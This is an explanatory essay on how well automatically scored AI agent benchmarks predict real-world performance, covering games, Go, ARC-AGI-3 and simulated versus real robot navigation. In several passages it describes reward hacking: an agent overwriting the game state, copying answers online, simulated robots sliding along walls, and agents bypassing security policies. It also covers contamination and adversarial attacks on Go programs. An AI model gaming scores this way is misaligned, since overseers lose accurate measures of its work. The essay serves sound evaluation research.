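# Automatically scored tasks as tests of AI agents, and how well their scores predict real-world performance

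## What an automatically scored task is and what its score could predict

An automatically scored task is a piece of work that an AI system does and a computer program scores with a number, without a human judge. The score may be points in a video game, money left in a simulated shop, the hours a factory schedule takes, or the number of software tests passed. Researchers and companies use such tasks to compare AI agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal. Readers usually take the scores as a sign of how well the agents would do at work that matters to someone. This is hard to check unless somebody has also measured a result outside the test, or at least on a harder test. Eight cases with both measurements follow: video games and Go, robots, scheduling, a competition for industrial maintenance agents, software repair, benchmarks open to shortcuts, shops, and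 paid work.

### The terms, in one small game

*Frozen Lake* is a game in Gymnasium, a software library for training agents. The agent starts in one corner of a grid of sixteen squares and has to reach the opposite corner. Four squares on the standard map are holes. On each turn the agent chooses left, down, right or up, but the ice is slippery, so it moves in the chosen direction only one time in three and otherwise slides to one side or the other. The agent scores 1 point for reaching the goal and 0 for anything else, including falling into a hole. The game ends when the agent reaches the goal, falls into a hole, or has made 100 moves.

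The agent here is whatever program picks the moves. The environment is the simulated lake, which takes each move, calculates where the player ends up and returns the new position. Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* describes the exchange as a loop of observation, action and response that runs until the attempt, called an "episode", ends. A reset then puts the player back at the start.

The reward is the number that an agent's developers train or tell it to maximize. The grader is the program that computes the automatic score. In Frozen Lake, the squares are numbered from 0 to 15, and the grader only has to check whether the player ends on 15. The score over many attempts is the share that succeed.

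The reward and the score are the same in this game, but they can differ. If an agent almost never reached the goal by chance, its developer might speed up learning by rewarding each step to the right with a tenth of a point, and still report only the share of lakes crossed as the score.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as a hundred lake maps, with a grader, used to compare agents. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of research on robots that learn, also counts the interface, the reset procedure and the scoring rule as parts of a benchmark. They belong there because two laboratories could run the same hundred maps and get scores that can't be compared, if one turned off Frozen Lake's slipperiness and the other didn't. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the AI company Anthropic, points out that a test of an agent is a test of the model together with its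 scaffold, the program that passes information to the model and carries out its actions.

Crossing a simulated lake has no practical use in itself, but a company that wanted a robot to carry parcels over an icy car park might choose the robot's software by its lake score. The score would then be a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the result people want, in this case delivered parcels.

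### Why programs can score these tasks, and what that leaves out

Games, simulations and scheduling problems have four properties that make them easy to score. Each one also removes something that real work contains.

The goal of an automatically scored task can be expressed as a number. A game's rules define winning, for example, and a factory schedule can be scored by when its last job finishes. *Research Update*, from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, describes such tasks as practical because a developer can reuse the same tests on every new system, they run fast, and no person has to review anything. It gives documentation as an example of work that is hard to score this way, because documentation is free prose and no simple test can tell good from bad. Much of what an employer wants is similarly hard to test, and nobody has written down a good part of it. A score computed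 from the final state also leaves out how the agent got there. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns that an agent can therefore score well while bypassing a security policy or skipping a confirmation that the user should have given.

Checking an answer can be easy even when finding one is hard. Wei uses sudoku as the standard example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, since solving a puzzle takes many trials but checking a filled grid is trivial. Scheduling is often similar. Ten jobs on a machine that needs a different cleaning time between each pair can run in 3,628,800 orders, but calculating the length of any one schedule takes only a few additions. Writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests once can widen the difference, because each later check then takes almost no effort.

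Much work is harder to check than to do. Checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, and Wei notes that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. Automatically scored tasks therefore underrepresent work whose results come late or stay in dispute. Wei also conjectures that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easy its answers are to verify. If that is right, agents improve fastest on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain, and rising scores overstate progress on other work. METR also raises this possibility.

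Automatic graders can also fail good solutions. Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The grader marked the solution as a failure, although it would have left the user better off.

Training depends most on being able to repeat a task. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whom Willison (2025) quotes, wants an environment to be resettable, efficient enough for a great many attempts, and "rewardable". In testing, repetition averages out luck, which plays a large part when an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. But in real work, a mistake such as giving a customer the wrong refund can't be reset. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which rates agents by how long their tasks take human experts, says that realistic tasks often involve other agents, limited resources, changing surroundings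 and a demand for high reliability, which its own tasks mostly lacked.

An agent's usefulness can depend on whether it must succeed every time or only once in several attempts. If an agent succeeds in 75% of attempts, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is about 98%, while the chance that all three succeed is about 42%, as Anthropic calculates. The same agent therefore works very well for someone who can try three times and keep the best result, but rather badly for a shop that gets one attempt with each of three customers.

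Finally, failure in a simulation harms nobody. In Frozen Lake, a fall scores 0 and so does standing still until time runs out, so the agent has no reason to prefer safe ice to a risky route, though the owner of the parcel robot would. A designer can make the evaluation account for some of these harms. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small grid games, gives the agent a visible reward but evaluates it on a separate performance function, which the agent never observes and which also measures how safely it behaved. This covers only the dangers that the designer thought of. Real trials also include dangers that the designer missed, but according to the survey of robot learning, each real trial needs hardware, a reset and its own scoring. A simulated score can stand in for real performance, according to the survey, only once it agrees with real trials.

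### Level, rank and change

A benchmark score can agree with real-world performance in level, rank or change. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of a benchmark's tasks. A buyer may expect it to succeed in about 80% of real jobs, which is a claim about level. The level gap is the difference between the success rate in the test and the success rate in use. Someone choosing between two agents needs only the one with the higher score to be better at work, which is a claim about rank. Rank agreement is how closely the test's ranking of agents matches their ranking by real-world results. A developer who spends a month raising the score from 80% to 85% is relying on a claim about change, that a gain in the test will bring a gain in use.

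These claims can come apart, as in an invented example with four agents and two possible sets of real results.

| Agent | Test score | Real success, first case | Real success, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 70 | 25 | 35 |
| C | 80 | 30 | 25 |
| D | 90 | 35 | 20 |

The usual way to summarise such a table is with a correlation coefficient. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the points on a graph of real success against test score lie to a straight line. It is 1 if they all lie on a rising line, −1 if they all lie on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no straight-line trend. The calculation multiplies each agent's difference from the average test score by its difference from the average real result, adds up the products, and divides the sum by a term for the spread of both sets of numbers, which keeps the answer between −1 and 1.

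In the first case, every ten-point difference in test score corresponds to a five-point difference in success rate in actual use, so the correlation coefficient is exactly 1. Yet the scores are far above the success rates. Agent D, for example, scores 90 on the test but succeeds 35% of the time in use. The coefficient doesn't reflect this gap because its calculation first subtracts the average score from each score and the average success rate from each success rate.

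Spearman's coefficient is the same calculation on ranks instead of values. In the second case, counting from the bottom, the agents rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on the test and 3, 4, 2, 1 in the real results. The differences are 2, 2, 1 and 3, and their squares add up to 18. Because there are no ties, the coefficient simplifies to 1 − 6 × 18 / (4 × 15), or −0.8. A buyer who picked the top scorer would get the worst of the four agents. Of the six pairs, only A and B are in the same order on the test as in the real results.

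The two coefficients are often close, but not always. If the real results were 20, 21, 22 and 60, Spearman's coefficient would be 1, since the order is intact, while Pearson's would drop to about 0.8 because of the jump from 22 to 60. Both coefficients should be read with caution when there are few agents. Four agents can finish in only 24 orders, so a test unrelated to the work would still produce a perfect Spearman correlation one time in 24.

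Predictive validity is how well scores on a test forecast results outside it. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as the correlation between an agent's rank on the test's tasks and its rank on tasks outside the test. This definition does not cover how well scores predict the level of an agent's performance outside the test, or changes in that level.

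The clearest measurement of all three together comes from image classifiers, programs that name the object in a photograph. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure behind ImageNet, the field's best-known collection of labelled photographs. They gathered 10,000 new pictures and ran a decade's worth of existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, with the best model going from 83% to 72%, so the level did not carry over even to photographs from the same source. The order of the models hardly changed, and each one-point gap in accuracy between models on the old pictures corresponded to a gap of about 1.1 points on the new ones. This last result is surprising because researchers had tuned their models against the same test pictures for years. If they had merely been fitting those pictures, the later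 gains should have shrunk on new ones.

That pattern extends quite far for classifiers. *ImageNot* (2024) used a dataset built to contrast with ImageNet, trained the same model designs on it from scratch, and found that their order was preserved again. The essay *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* concludes that rankings are the main result that carries over from such benchmarks, since accuracies do not replicate even between similar datasets. It also gives a reason to doubt that rankings of language models will carry over as well. These models train on large parts of the internet, outsiders cannot tell how much of their training data resembles the test, and a worse model may score higher only because it trained on more of that material.

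Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, gives a partial answer for agents. The study took eight agent benchmarks and tried to predict agents' full results from a fraction of the tasks. With the best way of choosing tasks, the rank correlation stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 in every check, including checks on agents with unfamiliar scaffolds. Rank was again easier to predict reliably than the scores themselves, for which the share of variation explained fell from 90% to 54%. But these were predictions of full scores on the same benchmark, and predicting performance in a real workplace is much harder. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) observes that developers rarely validate benchmarks against what happens in deployment.

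### Goodhart's law

The claim about change is the hardest of the three to support. Suppose the developers of agent A, in the first case in the table, work only on the test until A also scores 90. The perfect correlation among the four agents does not guarantee that A's real success will rise from 20 to 35, because that correlation describes the agents before anyone optimized them for the score.

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The popular version, which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) takes as its starting point, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This version is too blunt to be much use, since the ImageNet score was a target for years and its rankings held up. *Categorizing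 Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, which do different amounts of damage.

**Regressional.** The measure equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. The team will get better players than it would by picking at random, but not the best ones. Similarly, the top-scoring agent on a benchmark probably had some luck. If luck and skill follow bell curves of equal width, an agent that scores 20 points above average is on average only 10 points above average in skill. This effect occurs with every imperfect measure, but it is fairly mild, and the top scorer is still the best choice.

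The effect is no longer mild when the noise contains rare, enormous errors. *On Goodhart's law* analyzes the same simple model and finds only a weak effect for bell-curve noise. But when the noise has extreme values that are common enough compared with those of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. This suggests that a grader bug that occasionally gives full marks is worse than a small error in every mark, because choosing the agent with the highest score will favor agents that benefit from the bug.

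In the **extremal** case, the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Height helps at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. Similarly, a benchmark score may stop predicting real results when it is pushed well beyond the range in which anyone compared the two.

In the **causal** form, the person in charge changes the measure in a way that does not affect the goal. A teacher who writes in higher grades, for example, does not teach pupils anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a less blatant hypothetical case, in which the length of answers correlates with their quality because informative answers tend to be both long and good. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better.

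**Adversarial.** Someone else, pursuing their own goals, weakens the link between the score and what it is meant to measure. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant treat as doubtful history, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to kill for the reward. This variant differs from the causal one in who acts. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' grades and the teachers alter the grades, the problem is adversarial. With AI agents, the other party may be a developer who wants first place, or the agent itself, after training that rewarded only the score.

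### Four ways to a misleading score

People tend to use the following words loosely, but Frozen Lake is simple enough to keep them apart.

An agent overfits when it improves on the tasks it is tested on but not on others of the same kind. In Frozen Lake, the agent observes only the number of its square, so it can do well on a fixed map by learning one direction for each square. Those directions won't reliably work if the holes move.

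Contamination is the presence of test tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. A language model trained on a web page with all hundred maps and their best routes would score well from memory.

In a failure of transfer, an agent has a real skill, but the skill fails when the tasks, opponents or surroundings change. An agent that can cross any lake of this kind may fail on ice that moves it two squares at a time. Recht and colleagues give a similar explanation for most of the ImageNet drop. They attribute it to the new photographs being slightly harder, not to the models having overfitted to the old ones.

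Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. An agent with access to the game's memory could write 15 into the player's position without crossing the ice. Finding the answer online during a test and copying it is also reward hacking, whereas remembering the answer from training is contamination. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026), an audit of fifteen agent benchmarks, makes the same distinction.

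A hidden test consists of tasks that the organisers withhold from competitors and developers until the final scoring. It exposes overfitting and most contamination, because neither a list of directions nor a memorised route helps on a new map. But it doesn't catch the agent that writes 15 into memory, because that agent will score perfectly on every map. Somebody has to read the record of what that agent did to detect the cheating.

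## Video games and Go: high scores that fail on new levels and opponents

Atari games became the usual test of learning agents after researchers at the University of Alberta released the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets a program play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012; journal version 2013) presents the games as a way to evaluate "general, domain-independent agents". Its reasoning is that commercial designers made hundreds of these games to challenge people, so no researcher could have tailored them to a particular algorithm. Learning to play dozens of them would therefore be some evidence of a general ability to learn. The Alberta group tuned its programs on five games and reported results on fifty others.

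### Atari scores and how to average them

Points in one game mean nothing in another. A perfect score in *Boxing* is 100, while a good one in *Video Pinball* is close to a million. Researchers therefore convert each result into a human-normalised score:

100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "random" is the average score of a program that presses buttons at random, and "human" is the average score of a human games tester. An agent that scores 0 is no better than random play, and an agent that scores 100 matches the tester.

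Agent57, which the AI company DeepMind built in 2020, averaged 99.93 points in *Boxing*. Random play gets 0.1 and the tester got 12.1, so the agent's normalised score is 100 × 99.83 / 12, or about 832. In *Bowling* it averaged 240.33, against 23.1 for random play and 160.7 for the tester, which gives about 158. *Skiing* counts time as negative points. The agent averaged −4,203, according to the score table in *Agent57* (2020), against −17,098 for random play and −4,337 for the tester. Its normalised score is therefore about 101, just above the tester's 100.

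The mean of these three scores is 364 and the median is 158. *Boxing* accounts for most of the mean because the tester barely beat random play, which makes the divisor tiny. If the agent's *Skiing* score fell to 0, the mean would still be 330 and the median wouldn't change.

DeepMind reported in 2015 that its deep Q-network, or DQN, had learned 49 games from the screen and the score, and had reached at least 75% of the human tester's level in 29 of them. By 2017 a successor called Rainbow had a median of 223% of the tester's level over 57 games, but it got less than a tenth of the tester's score in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the first reward comes only after a long series of correct moves. Agent57 was the first to beat the tester in all 57 games. MuZero, from 2019, had a higher mean and median than Agent57 but stayed below the tester in six games. Beating the tester in every game is arguably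 closer to what the Alberta group had in mind than getting a high average.

Agent57 also needed nearly 80 billion frames of play, or about 42 years at the console's normal speed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a successor that passed the tester in every game using one two-hundredth as many frames. In the paper's score table, Agent57 averaged only 34 points in *Bowling* after one billion frames, a normalised score of about 8, while the successor averaged 262, or about 173. A claim that an agent plays at human level is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the agent practised.

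### Memorised moves

Researchers trained DQN and its successors separately on each game and then tested them on that same game. The games in the original Arcade Learning Environment were also deterministic, so the same button presses from the same start always gave the same result. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software library for such experiments, points out that determinism rewards agents for memorising sequences of actions. One program, the Brute, searched for a sequence that scored well and replayed it, without needing to recognise anything on the screen.

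In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) reviewed how researchers had been using the games and found that their evaluation methods had diverged widely. They also introduced "sticky actions" to counter memorisation. At each step, the game has a fixed chance, usually 25%, of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If a memorised route has twenty changes of direction, the chance that all twenty take effect on time is 0.75 to the power of 20, or about 0.3%. To correct for a late turn, an agent has to react to what is on the screen instead of replaying memorised actions.

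*Dopamine* compares DQN and Rainbow with and without sticky actions. Scores usually fell with sticky actions, but Rainbow still beat DQN. The easier test, without sticky actions, therefore overstated how well these two agents played but ranked them correctly.

### Levels the agent has not seen

Sticky actions disturb the timing of an agent's moves, but the maze or the row of aliens stays the same. Testing whether an agent has learned a game or only its particular levels requires new levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Karl Cobbe and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI, describes CoinRun, a game built for this purpose. A character starts at the far left of each level and must reach a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin gives a reward. A program generates each level from a number, so the researchers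 could make as many levels as they liked and knew exactly which ones an agent had seen. They also kept the game simple enough that, with enough levels and training time, their agents learned to play nearly perfectly on all of them. The difficulty of the game therefore can't explain a failure on new levels.

The team trained nine agents for 256 million steps each. Eight trained on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new level every time. All nine then played levels they had never seen. Although the game only involves running to the right and jumping over things, agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did much worse on the new levels than on the old ones, and some gap remained even at 16,000. The ninth agent, which had played about two million levels once each, did best.

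*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extended the experiment to the sixteen Procgen games, in which a generator varies the layout, the artwork, and where and when things appear. Agents overfitted to small sets of levels in almost every game, and in some they had to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they scored as well on new levels as on the training levels.

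Later researchers turned this finding into a test. They usually train an agent on the first 200 levels of each game for 25 million steps, then score it on the full range of levels, according to *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Since 200 levels are far too few for ordinary methods to generalise well, the score measures how well a method generalises from little experience. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used a similar design with 500 CoinRun levels, and its gold standard was an agent trained on unlimited levels. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a 2020 Procgen competition that was, as far as its organisers knew, the first to isolate generalisation across a broad set of generated games.

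Testing on unseen levels, however many, only reveals failures that depend on features the level generator varies. Every CoinRun level has its coin at the far right, so an agent that has learned to run right scores as well as one that has learned to look for coins, on both old and new levels. When Langosco, Koch and colleagues moved the coin elsewhere in a 2022 experiment, trained agents still dodged obstacles but ran past the coin to the end of the level.

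### A Go program that loses to bad players

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture stones by surrounding them. The game has no levels to memorise, and every game soon reaches a position nobody has seen before. KataGo, an open-source program that learned mostly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human professional. If any score proved robust skill, one would expect a rating like KataGo's to do so.

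Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well. Its main method was to get KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then surround it. KataGo treated the group as safe until it was too late. The method also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help.

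KataGo's weakness did not show in its rating because a rating summarises results only against the opponents a player has met. In the Elo system, also used in chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games for every one lost. However, a strategy that beats KataGo nearly every time does not lower its rating if nobody uses it, and if one opponent in 10,000 did, KataGo would lose one extra game in 10,000. More games against the usual opponents would have made the rating more precise without exposing the weakness. Self-play has a similar limit, since a program that never tries the attack against itself gets no practice at defending against it.

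Elo ratings also place every player on a single scale of strength. The adversary doesn't fit anywhere on that scale, because it beats KataGo, one of the strongest players in the world, but plays poorly by ordinary standards. KataGo's rating is still an excellent guide for someone who wants a sparring partner, but a bad one for anyone whose opponents have a reason to search for weaknesses.

Wang and colleagues found that versions of KataGo trained on the attack still had the underlying weakness. In 2024 a follow-up by Tseng and colleagues, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trap, repeated rounds in which attacker and defender each trained against the other, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries defeated all three, winning 91%, 81% and 78% of their games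 respectively. Most of the successful attacks were again variations on the ring.

### Unfamiliar games for language models

Testing language models on games raises another problem, because a model may have read the rules and a walkthrough during training. The ARC Prize Foundation tried to avoid this in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games it launched in March 2026, by using only games that its own studio invented. The agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The other 110 form two hidden sets, which are harder than the public games and deliberately unlike them.

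The score compares the number of moves an agent needs with a human baseline, which is roughly the median for people who completed the level. If the baseline is *h* moves and the agent takes *a*, its score for the level is 100 × (*h*/*a*)² percent, capped slightly above 100%. An agent that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count more. In a five-level game, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last. An agent that solves only the first three levels, taking twice the baseline number of moves on each, gets 6/15 of 25%, or 10%, for the game. An agent can therefore score low even if it solves many of the levels.

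Humans can solve every game in the sense that at least two of the ten people who tried each one finished it, which was the foundation's condition for keeping a game. OpenAI estimates from the published game records that the average tester would score about 48% on the public games.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best language model scored 0.5% on the semi-private set, a hidden set that the foundation uses to test commercial models. Less than six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, in one of its runs the model used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Instead, it found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand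 a game.

### How much of the score belongs to the scaffold

Astra also scored 62.7% on the same games. The two results came from different scaffolds around the model, each of which ARC Prize calls a "harness". ARC Prize's standard scaffold is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The "provider adapter" uses OpenAI's own software, which keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it gets long.

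OpenAI had argued this point some weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 13.3% on the public games. OpenAI's engineers found that the standard scaffold at the time deleted the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history, so the model had to work out the game again each time. With both settings changed, it scored 38.3% and produced a sixth as much text. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that a uniform set-up without any provider's special settings keeps the comparison fair.

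Both sides have a point, but they are answering different questions. A buyer who will use Astra through OpenAI's software learns more from the score with that software. Someone comparing models from several companies may prefer equal conditions, though these can handicap one model more than another. The latest results show that the choice affects the models' ranking as well as their scores. The standard scores of the three newer models below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the 97.7% figure comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't label the scaffold.

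| Model | Standard scaffold | Highest score listed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable 5.2 leads by eleven points in the first column and comes third in the second, but the order in the second means very little because all four models score within three points of the maximum. Reports have also mixed the columns. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol uses a provider-adapter score for Astra and a standard score for Sol. The standard scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still an enormous improvement.

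A scaffold built for particular games may not help on others. Before launch, the foundation hired researchers to write scaffolds with access to three public games, then tested the scaffolds on the other games. One scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. The foundation also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Like the Brute, it works because the games are deterministic.

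For this reason, the public-set results on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* are weak evidence of how well agents would play unfamiliar games. They range from 5.2% to 100%, and most are the developers' own figures. The chip company NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, but the 100% also comes from the public games. The 30% is the model's score on the harder hidden games, so part of the gain comes from the change of test.

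Careful engineering can still help on games the engineers haven't seen. The foundation's 2026 competition required agents to run offline on limited hardware, and the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with a compressed open model and a single graphics card. The agent tests guesses about the rules with short bursts of moves and records in files what it has confirmed or ruled out. Frieder attributes the result to many such choices combined rather than to any single one.

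### Familiar games and live opponents

Kaggle Game Arena, which Google launched in 2025, has language models play each other. Chessdom reported that in the first chess ranking, the models received the position as text and had no tools and no check on whether a move was legal. Each pair played more than forty games. The ranking comes from a long all-play-all series rather than the knockout exhibition that OpenAI's o3 won, because a few games leave too much to luck, as Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains. The Arena has since added poker and the bluffing game Werewolf, where two Gemini 3 models led in January 2026, according to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. An opponent that adapts is harder to memorise than a fixed level. But the ratings only measure play against a handful of other language models, and KataGo's history suggests that such ratings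 can miss a lot.

Pokémon has become a popular endurance test because finishing a game takes many thousands of moves. It is a poor test of learning something new, since the internet is full of Pokémon guides. The help that models get also varies a lot. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* in 2025 with a scaffold that supplied information from the game's memory, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol later finished *Pokémon FireRed* from the screen images alone. Better evidence of adaptation comes from a single run, mentioned by OpenAI, in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game that came out after the model's training data ended.

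### What game scores predict

ARC Prize's list of results allows a rough check of whether one kind of puzzle score predicts another. Nineteen models on it have scores for both ARC-AGI-3, which consists of games, and the older ARC-AGI-2, in which the model works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Spearman's coefficient between the two sets of scores is about 0.89, so the tests rank the models in a similar order, but models that did well on the grids could still score very low on the games. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the grids and 7.8% on the games, and Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.6%. The correlation may overstate how well one kind of puzzle score predicts another, because the same foundation designed both tests and the list mixes scaffolds. Contamination may also have raised the grid scores. Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, used ARC's private numbering of colours in its reasoning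 although the prompt had not mentioned it.

There is less evidence from outside puzzles, but it suggests that game scores can either understate or overstate a model's abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, in the same months that it was scoring 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Taken as a measure of general reasoning, the game score would have badly underestimated the model. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two models in the title, which had scored 97.7% and 100% on the games.

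ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and definite goals and lack the open-endedness of the real world. But it argues that they require skills many real tasks also require: exploring, forming a model of how things work, choosing a goal and planning. It also argues that ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the series, detected the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, before they became widely useful for programming. This claim comes from the test's makers, with hindsight, and concerns only one turning point, though most benchmarks can offer less evidence than that.

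Games also let people see why an agent fails. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recorded attempts by two models that had scored below 0.5%. In one common failure, a model correctly noticed a move's local effect but built a wrong theory of the whole game around it. OpenAI's engineers say this analysis led them to look at their own model's attempts, where they found the missing memory. The move-by-move record revealed that the scaffold was partly responsible for the failures.

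The strongest argument for games is probably the control they give an experimenter. Cobbe's team could count how many levels an agent had to train on before it also played well on new ones, and Wang's team could play KataGo as many times as it took to find a reliable way to win. To test an agent that handles invoices in the same way, a company would need thousands of new invoices with known answers and someone trying hard to fool the agent.

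## Robots: the same controllers tested in simulation and in real rooms

A robot's controller is the program that turns camera images into movements. Researchers can run the same controller in a simulator and on a physical robot and compare the success rates, so robotics has unusually direct measurements of how well an automatic score predicts a real result. They would like to rely on the simulated score because real trials are so expensive that most studies report only a few, such as 20 to 40, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025). With 30 trials, chance alone typically moves a 50% success rate by about 9 percentage points. Researchers still don't routinely run both tests. *Agentic Intelligence for the Physical World* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of coding agents that write programs for robots,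 notes that whether a pass in simulation carries over to hardware "is rarely measured".

### A laboratory room and its copy

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020) tested nine agents on a simple navigation task. A small wheeled robot called LoCoBot receives a camera image and the distance and direction of a goal. At each step it can turn 30 degrees left or right, drive 25 centimetres forward, or stop. An attempt succeeds if the robot stops within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 200 steps.

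The room measured 6.5 by 10 metres. The team set out cardboard boxes as obstacles in three layouts, scanned each layout with a 3D camera, and loaded the scans into Habitat, a simulator used for a public navigation challenge in 2019. A laser scanner on the robot tracked the robot's position to within about 7 centimetres, so a program could score the real attempts as well as the simulated ones.

All nine agents had learned to navigate in simulated buildings, and none had seen this room. They differed in their sensors and in the simulator settings used to train them. Each agent made five trips in each of the three arrangements, three times over, for a total of 405 real attempts and 405 simulated ones. The real attempts took 40.5 hours, while the simulated ones took less than a minute.

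The study's main measure, the Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient (SRCC), is the Pearson correlation across agents between average score in simulation and average score in reality. Under settings close to the 2019 challenge's, the SRCC for success rate was only 0.18. All but one of the agents succeeded almost every time in the simulator, so simulated scores were of little use for distinguishing them, even though their success on the robot varied widely.

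The team also used a stricter measure, success weighted by path length (SPL). A failed attempt scores 0, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken. A robot that drives 5 metres when the shortest route is 4 metres scores 0.8. The SRCC for SPL was 0.603, but the simulator put 9 of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order.

### Sliding along walls

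Much of the disagreement came from how collisions were handled. The real robot stops when its bumper touches a wall, but in Habitat an agent that hit a wall at an angle slid along it, as characters do in many video games to make the controls feel smoother. Some agents learned in training to cut corners by pushing into obstacles and sliding around them, which is a form of reward hacking. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to end, even through an obstacle, so a route with slides could look shorter than the shortest possible one.

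With sliding on, two of the agents nearly tied in the simulated copy of the room, with SPL scores of 0.81 and 0.80, but on the robot they scored 0.74 and 0.58. With sliding off, their simulated scores were 0.70 and 0.44, a clear gap in the same order as on the robot.

Kadian and colleagues looked for the simulator settings that gave the highest SRCC, trying sliding on and off, each with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best settings had no sliding and no random error. With these settings, SRCC rose from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.603 to 0.875 for SPL, and the number of wrongly ordered pairs fell from nine to five. The challenge settings also had no random error, so the whole improvement came from switching off sliding. Adding movement errors modelled on real robots made the predictions worse, perhaps because the error model was inaccurate. The team argues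 that researchers should judge a simulator by how well it predicts, and that it can predict well without being a perfect replica.

The rise to 0.844 may somewhat overstate the improvement, because the team chose the settings using the same nine agents and did not test those settings on others. Nine agents also give an imprecise estimate, with a conventional 95% interval from about 0.41 to 0.97.

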